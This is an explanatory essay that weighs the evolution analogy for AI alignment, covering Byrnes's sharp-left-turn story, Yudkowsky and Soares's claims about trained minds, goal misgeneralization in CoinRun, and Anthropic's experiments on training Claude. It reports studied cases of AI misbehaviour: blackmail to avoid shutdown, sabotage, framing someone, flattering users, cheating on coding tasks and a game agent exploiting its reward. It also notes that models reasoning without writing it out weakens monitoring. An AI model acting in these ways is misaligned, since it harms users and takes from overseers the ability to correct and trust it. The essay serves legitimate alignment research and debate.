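| People learn during their lifetimes | The AI goes through training |
| Adults keep learning | The trained AI keeps learning |
| Ev leaves people alone for 100,000 years | AIs work and invent things without detailed human understanding or approval |
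| People come to want things that Ev did not foresee | AIs come to want things that their programmers did not foresee |

Byrnes uses the story to answer a common objection to the evolution analogy, that evolution sets only the "hyperparameters" of minds. In machine learning, hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training starts, such as how fast a network learns. CuriousApe11 made a version of this point and, like Pope, compared gradient descent to learning inside the brain. Byrnes agrees, so in his story Ev chooses the architecture, learning rules and drives, but people still end up with desires she did not expect. The objection therefore works against the original analogy but not against his replacement.

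The story also avoids the argument between Soares and Cannell over whether humans have failed by evolution's standards. Byrnes says it is pointless to ask whether Ev would be pleased if people replaced their DNA with an artificial molecule that resists cancer, because she is fictional and readers can give her whichever goal they like. His argument requires only that she would be surprised. This makes the story easier to defend but weakens the warning, because a surprise can be harmless. Byrnes concludes only that AI developers might be surprised too, and that some of the surprises might be unpleasant.

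Some of the analogy's lessons are reassuring. Ev was away for 100,000 years, whereas developers can watch their AIs and intervene, and Byrnes accepts that this is a big difference. Developers might also find a concept such as human welfare inside a trained AI and make it an explicit goal, which Ev could not do. And people often know what they want without knowing how to get it. Byrnes, for example, has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is against making one. Pope and the AI researcher Beren Millidge argue on these grounds that an AI could apply human preferences to things that no human knows how to do.

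Individual people also don't always want what would activate their reward circuits. Byrnes, for example, doesn't want to take cocaine. Over many generations, though, he sees cultures drifting toward things that satisfy innate drives more directly than anything in Ev's trials, such as ice cream and social media. He thinks people's most cherished values have held up better because they come from social drives, which technology cannot yet exploit very well. He worries that convincing virtual friends could change that.

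Byrnes also worries about supervision. Testing before release can reveal only so much about an AI that will go on to have new ideas. He has observed a great deal of human behavior and is still radically uncertain about what humanity will do. People also cannot approve every step if they want an AI to run a company, since the job consists largely of figuring out things that nobody predicted. A firm that keeps pausing its AIs to inspect them could lose out to a more careless one. Byrnes leans pessimistic, "although who knows". One way he mentions to live with the uncertainty is to give AIs human-like social and moral drives and then accept whatever they come to value, much as people entrust the future to their children.

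### Learning without a teacher

Ev's surprise depends on people having gone far beyond what they knew when she left. Byrnes calls the ability to do this autonomous learning and gives it three ingredients:

1. **Generation:** producing and sharing new ideas.
2. **Selection:** keeping the ideas that are true or useful.
3. **Open-ended accumulation:** building new ideas on the ones that survived.

Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture explains how people pass on ideas but neglects the other two. A group that shares ideas without sorting them accumulates nonsense.

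Selection can use outside evidence, such as an experiment, or what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Natural selection works entirely by trial and error, while mathematicians can rely almost entirely on discernment. A group of them locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, although no new data went in. Pope expects AIs that teach themselves to depend on gathering new data. Byrnes thinks this overlooks how much depends on discernment, which helps people choose experiments and interpret the results, and which improves with practice.

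Byrnes explains the sharp left turn in the same way. The three ingredients together give a mind new abilities, which put it in situations its designer never tested. He expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and fears that people will waste that time.

In 2025, Byrnes wrote that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture on its own. That is now out of date. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*,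 November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Lean supplies only some of the judgment that Byrnes had in mind. It rejects invalid steps, and an AI can use that feedback to improve. But it accepts a pointless theorem as readily as an important one, and it doesn't show which intermediate result to aim for or when to abandon an approach. Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that computer checks also confirmed a version of only 76,000 lines, less than a hundredth of the original length. Both versions are equally correct by Lean's standard. Choosing a route to the proof took judgment, and if Claude outpaced Alpöge near the end, Claude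 very probably supplied some of it.

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes accepts that AI has some discernment, since a chatbot can often tell whether an idea is plausible. He objects that its conclusions do not last. A person who rejects a belief changes their permanent memory, but a language model released to the public keeps new conclusions only in its context window, the text it is currently working with, unless developers train it again. In mathematics, a library of checked proofs can partly make up for this, since any later AI can build on it. Moral philosophy, military strategy and AI safety have no comparable way to check conclusions, so the proof doesn't show that AI can learn autonomously in those fields.

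### Language models

Byrnes's account best fits an AI that learns continuously from a reward function, as he thinks the brain does. He doesn't expect today's language models to become AGI. Many AI researchers disagree, and the essay in Asterisk concedes that if they are right, his model of the brain has little bearing on AI safety.

Unlike Ev's humans, language models begin by predicting text that people wrote, with nothing that corresponds to hunger or pain. They pick up human ideas about right and wrong before developers start rewarding particular behavior. A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* contrasts the few crude drives that Ev installed with the millions of personal anecdotes, court rulings and philosophy books that a language model learns from. This is a strong point in the developers' favor, and it makes the problem of the genome less severe, because developers can wait until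 a model has the concept of honesty and then reward honest answers.

Byrnes replied that the sharp left turn has not happened yet, so we cannot infer from the good behavior of current models what will happen after it. Language models have improved because people gave them bigger networks, new data and new training methods, whereas humans got from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains and no outside help. This difference is real, but his prediction is still as hard to test in advance as Soares's.

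A model may understand what people want without pursuing it, so the reward that developers add later has to train it to do so. When developers write that reward, their position is more like Ev's, because they write a rule for behavior they can picture and the model may find other ways to satisfy it. Chen and Macosko compare people's appetite for refined sugar to the behavior of an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game and scored higher by circling endlessly to collect power-ups than by finishing the race.

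## The general claim about trained minds and the experiments that bear on it

Yudkowsky and Soares rely less on evolution to make their case in the online supplements to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They contrast minds that engineers design with minds that people grow by rewarding good behavior without understanding what produces it. Their general claim is that growing a mind gives people only weak control over what it comes to want. Natural selection and gradient descent could differ in many ways and still share this weakness.

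### Why squirrels bury nuts

In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares use squirrels as their example. A squirrel with a slight urge to hide nuts was a little more likely to survive the winter, and over many generations the urge became a compulsion. To hide nuts because it wanted descendants and knew that winter was coming, a squirrel would need a brain with concepts of winter, food and mating. Squirrels had to survive the winter long before any of them could have had such a brain. The urge worked right away, so selection favored it. But the urge is crude. In some studies, squirrels lost more than 70% of their nuts, mostly because they seemed to forget where they had put them.

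Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent likewise strengthens whatever most easily improves behavior, even if the programmers intended something else. They think this is why chatbots flatter people. Training often rewarded flattery, and the chatbots seem to have acquired an urge to flatter, which can do serious harm when a user is close to psychosis. They add that training data is ambiguous. It would fit both an AI that wants to help people and one that wants people to say it helped, even if neither had squirrel-like urges.

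The squirrel example depends on the urge coming before the understanding, but language models have the concepts first. Yudkowsky and Soares still think a superintelligence would probably pass through a stage with many shallow drives, though they call this just one way for things to go wrong. Their more basic claim is that growing a mind will get complicated somehow, which is hard to deny but also hard to test. The flattery example has a different weakness, because if the training rewarded flattery, the mistake was in the reward and the chatbots learned what their developers taught them.

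### Yudkowsky's reply to Pope

Pope had made a similar point about ice cream in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), his response to a podcast interview. Yudkowsky had said that evolution built people to want honey and gazelle meat, and that they ended up wanting ice cream. Pope answered that a taste for ice cream is what rewards normally produce. He concluded that developers should avoid rewarding bad actions, though he did not say this would be easy.

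A commenter described Yudkowsky's worry using two rules, *f* and *g*, that give the same answer in every training example. Developers who want the model to learn *g* can convey that only through examples, and if they haven't thought of *f*, they don't know to rule it out.

Yudkowsky replied briefly, calling the post "kinda long" and asking for its strongest point. Pope chose his section on whether AIs improve themselves, but said he was most interested in a response on evolution. Yudkowsky responded on self-improvement, saying Pope had misunderstood a remark about GPT-4. He also suggested that critics pick an item from *AGI Ruin* rather than an unscripted podcast. Pope pointed out that he had already done this in his 2022 essay, which quotes the item on evolution. The supplements come closer to answering him on evolution, because they discuss how natural selection differs from gradient descent.

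### What each process can write

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede two large differences. The first is that AIs learn from human text and artificial problems, while human ancestors had to find mates and allies in small groups. The second, which Pope had stressed, is that selection shapes only the genome, while gradient descent shapes the network itself.

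The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases of four kinds. Each base takes 2 bits to record, so the whole genome takes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about 1,000 times as much. These figures measure storage space rather than useful content, and much of the genome is repetitive. They also leave out what a person learns, which is stored in the brain. But they give a rough idea of how much each outer optimizer, evolution or training, can set directly.

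Yudkowsky and Soares think AI is *less* likely to be friendly because a model can store more than a genome can. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a genome is too small to encode everything needed to fake it. Genes that made people care about their friends were a simpler solution. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns in a model, so that shortcut is less necessary. A model can learn to predict what a loyal friend would say without becoming one, just as it can predict what a drunk person would say without getting drunk.

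Critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same difference. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue, like Pope, that gradient descent controls motives much more finely than selection does, so they expect a much closer match between training and behavior. They give the example that a person who grows up in a culture where everyone thinks it is immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

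The additional capacity lets developers fit a model's behavior more closely to their examples. It doesn't determine whether the model will follow *f* or *g* in situations the examples don't cover. The lending case is encouraging here, because people do apply what they learned as children to loans they have never seen before. But they learn with human brains and social drives, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that AIs have anything similar.

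### Selective breeding

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because developers can shape training on purpose. If people bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he expects they would probably succeed, at least within the present range of human behavior. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might not break down until the humans it produced were far more capable than we are.

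A later version of the objection uses dogs. People bred them to live with people, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. Dogs don't pursue inclusive genetic fitness, but that is irrelevant because their breeders never wanted them to. Developers also have advantages over breeders, since they don't have to wait for a lucky mutation and their models can learn complex concepts, such as human welfare, that nobody could breed into a dog. Still, a dog can be a good pet without wanting what is good for people. Superintelligent dogs, for example, might replace us with owners who played with them more.

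A member of MIRI's staff, giving a personal view, answered with the example of tigers. Tigers are bright orange even though they hide in jungles, because their prey can't easily tell orange from green and so selection did nothing to prevent the color. Developers may be similarly blind to some features of an AI, and those features could matter later. Even breeders, who start with a familiar animal, ended up with pugs that struggle to breathe.

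The tiger example shows that selection can leave a trait unchecked, but not that the trait will be dangerous. Another critic objected that neural networks do not pick at random among the rules that fit their training. They tend to learn simple ones, so defenders can't just point out that many strange minds would pass the same tests, and need a reason to think that the simplest rule is bad. The staff member agreed that networks favor simple rules but did not think this tendency was strong enough to remove the problem.

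### The agent that ran past the coin

In an early example, an AI agent learned a simple but wrong rule for playing a video game called CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the agent to cross levels full of enemies and obstacles. It received 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place, it still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but it generally ignored the coin.

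The agent could still collect a coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also examined what the agent had learned to pursue. One part of the agent chose moves, and another estimated how much reward was coming. The estimates were highest near the wall at the end of a level, whether or not there was a coin. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent trying to reach the wall should have stopped there, but this one went through and kept moving right all 114 times. The reward was for coins, but the part that estimated reward had learned to value the wall, and the part that chose moves had learned to go right.

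To tell a wrong goal from incompetence, one can compare how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed routine. The researchers tried this in a small grid world. The probability of goal-directed behavior was 0.9999 for an agent that went to where its target used to be, and 0.0674 for one that had only memorized a route and got lost when its starting point changed.

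These results support the general claim, because the reward was correct and the agent still learned the wrong goal. But the problem was easy to fix. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent did much better. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. Developers can have good control over what an agent learns once they know which two rules their examples fail to distinguish. The CoinRun researchers knew this because they had created the ambiguity themselves. Their agent was also a small network trained only on the game, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model that already understands what its developers want.

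### Training Claude on other people's dilemmas

In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI reading a company's email learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem in the Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats where the model had no tools and could not act on its own. They think that in the dilemmas the model fell back on what it had read about AIs, including science fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

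The researchers gave different kinds of extra training to Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it took the unethical option, averaging over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
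| Similar examples, in which the AI also reasons about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% or less |

The advice worked at least as well as the largest set of examples, even though it had about a twenty-eighth as much text and was much less like the test. It also led to better behavior on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% when Claude had not first rewritten each piece to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

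This is the best evidence here against the general claim, because the training carried over to situations quite unlike it. But training directly on the dilemmas lowered the test scores without improving behavior on the separate audits, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this direct training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Developers who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work, and they do not claim that the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

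Stories about good AIs had much less effect in an experiment by OpenAI. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same number about AIs that behave badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, coding and other reasoning, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the copies differed as expected. On most of the more realistic chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad AIs differed little. When the models worked as agents, all three had about the same average score. Kutasov and colleagues used different documents, many about Claude's own character, and followed them with chat training. Either difference might explain their better results.

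A third experiment comes closest to testing *f* against *g*. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of how they should behave, then on examples of good behavior. Models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that examples of behavior do not determine what a model will value, but the developers were able to determine it through their choice of which documents to train the model on first.

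Success of this kind is not yet normal. In December 2026, seven months after the Claude experiments, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (Lindsey, 2026). He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results in *Teaching Claude Why*, because some training carries over well even though developers can't yet count on it.

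### Whether any result could refute the claim

Barnett and colleagues, who work at the AI company Mechanize, say that Yudkowsky and Soares have made their theory impossible to refute. They argue that millions of people use AIs every day, often in situations their training did not cover, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence, since its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned. That is possible, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee today's language models and have explained each new result only after it appeared.

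The charge is unfair when applied to the modest claim that a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of this idea to at least 2016, years before they demonstrated it in CoinRun. The book's stronger thesis is that a mature AI's preferences will almost certainly conflict with ours however its developers train it. The charge is much fairer there, because no experiment on present models can directly test that thesis.

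Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on present models when the results suit them. They cite blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery as behavior that their theory of "alien drives" predicts. If blackmail is evidence for the theory, training that nearly eliminates blackmail must be evidence against it, at least when the improvement extends beyond the test. Barnett and colleagues object that people do all of these things, so the behavior fits human drives better than alien ones. Anthropic's explanation partly supports this objection, because people wrote the stories that Claude apparently fell back on. But the developers did not want Claude to act out those stories, so the blackmail still shows weak control over the model.

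The general claim would be hard to defend if developers could regularly predict, from how they trained a model, what it will pursue in new situations. In a good test, outsiders would choose the situations and keep them secret until the developers had written down their predictions. One success would not mean much, since the claim is about how much control developers usually have. Repeated success across successive generations of increasingly capable models would be strong evidence against it. The claim would gain support if the predictions kept failing even after developers had varied the training and removed every ambiguity they could find.

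Such a test would have to examine more than behavior, because a model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is to win approval can act alike for a long time. A model's written reasoning is becoming less useful for telling them apart. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and his team is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.
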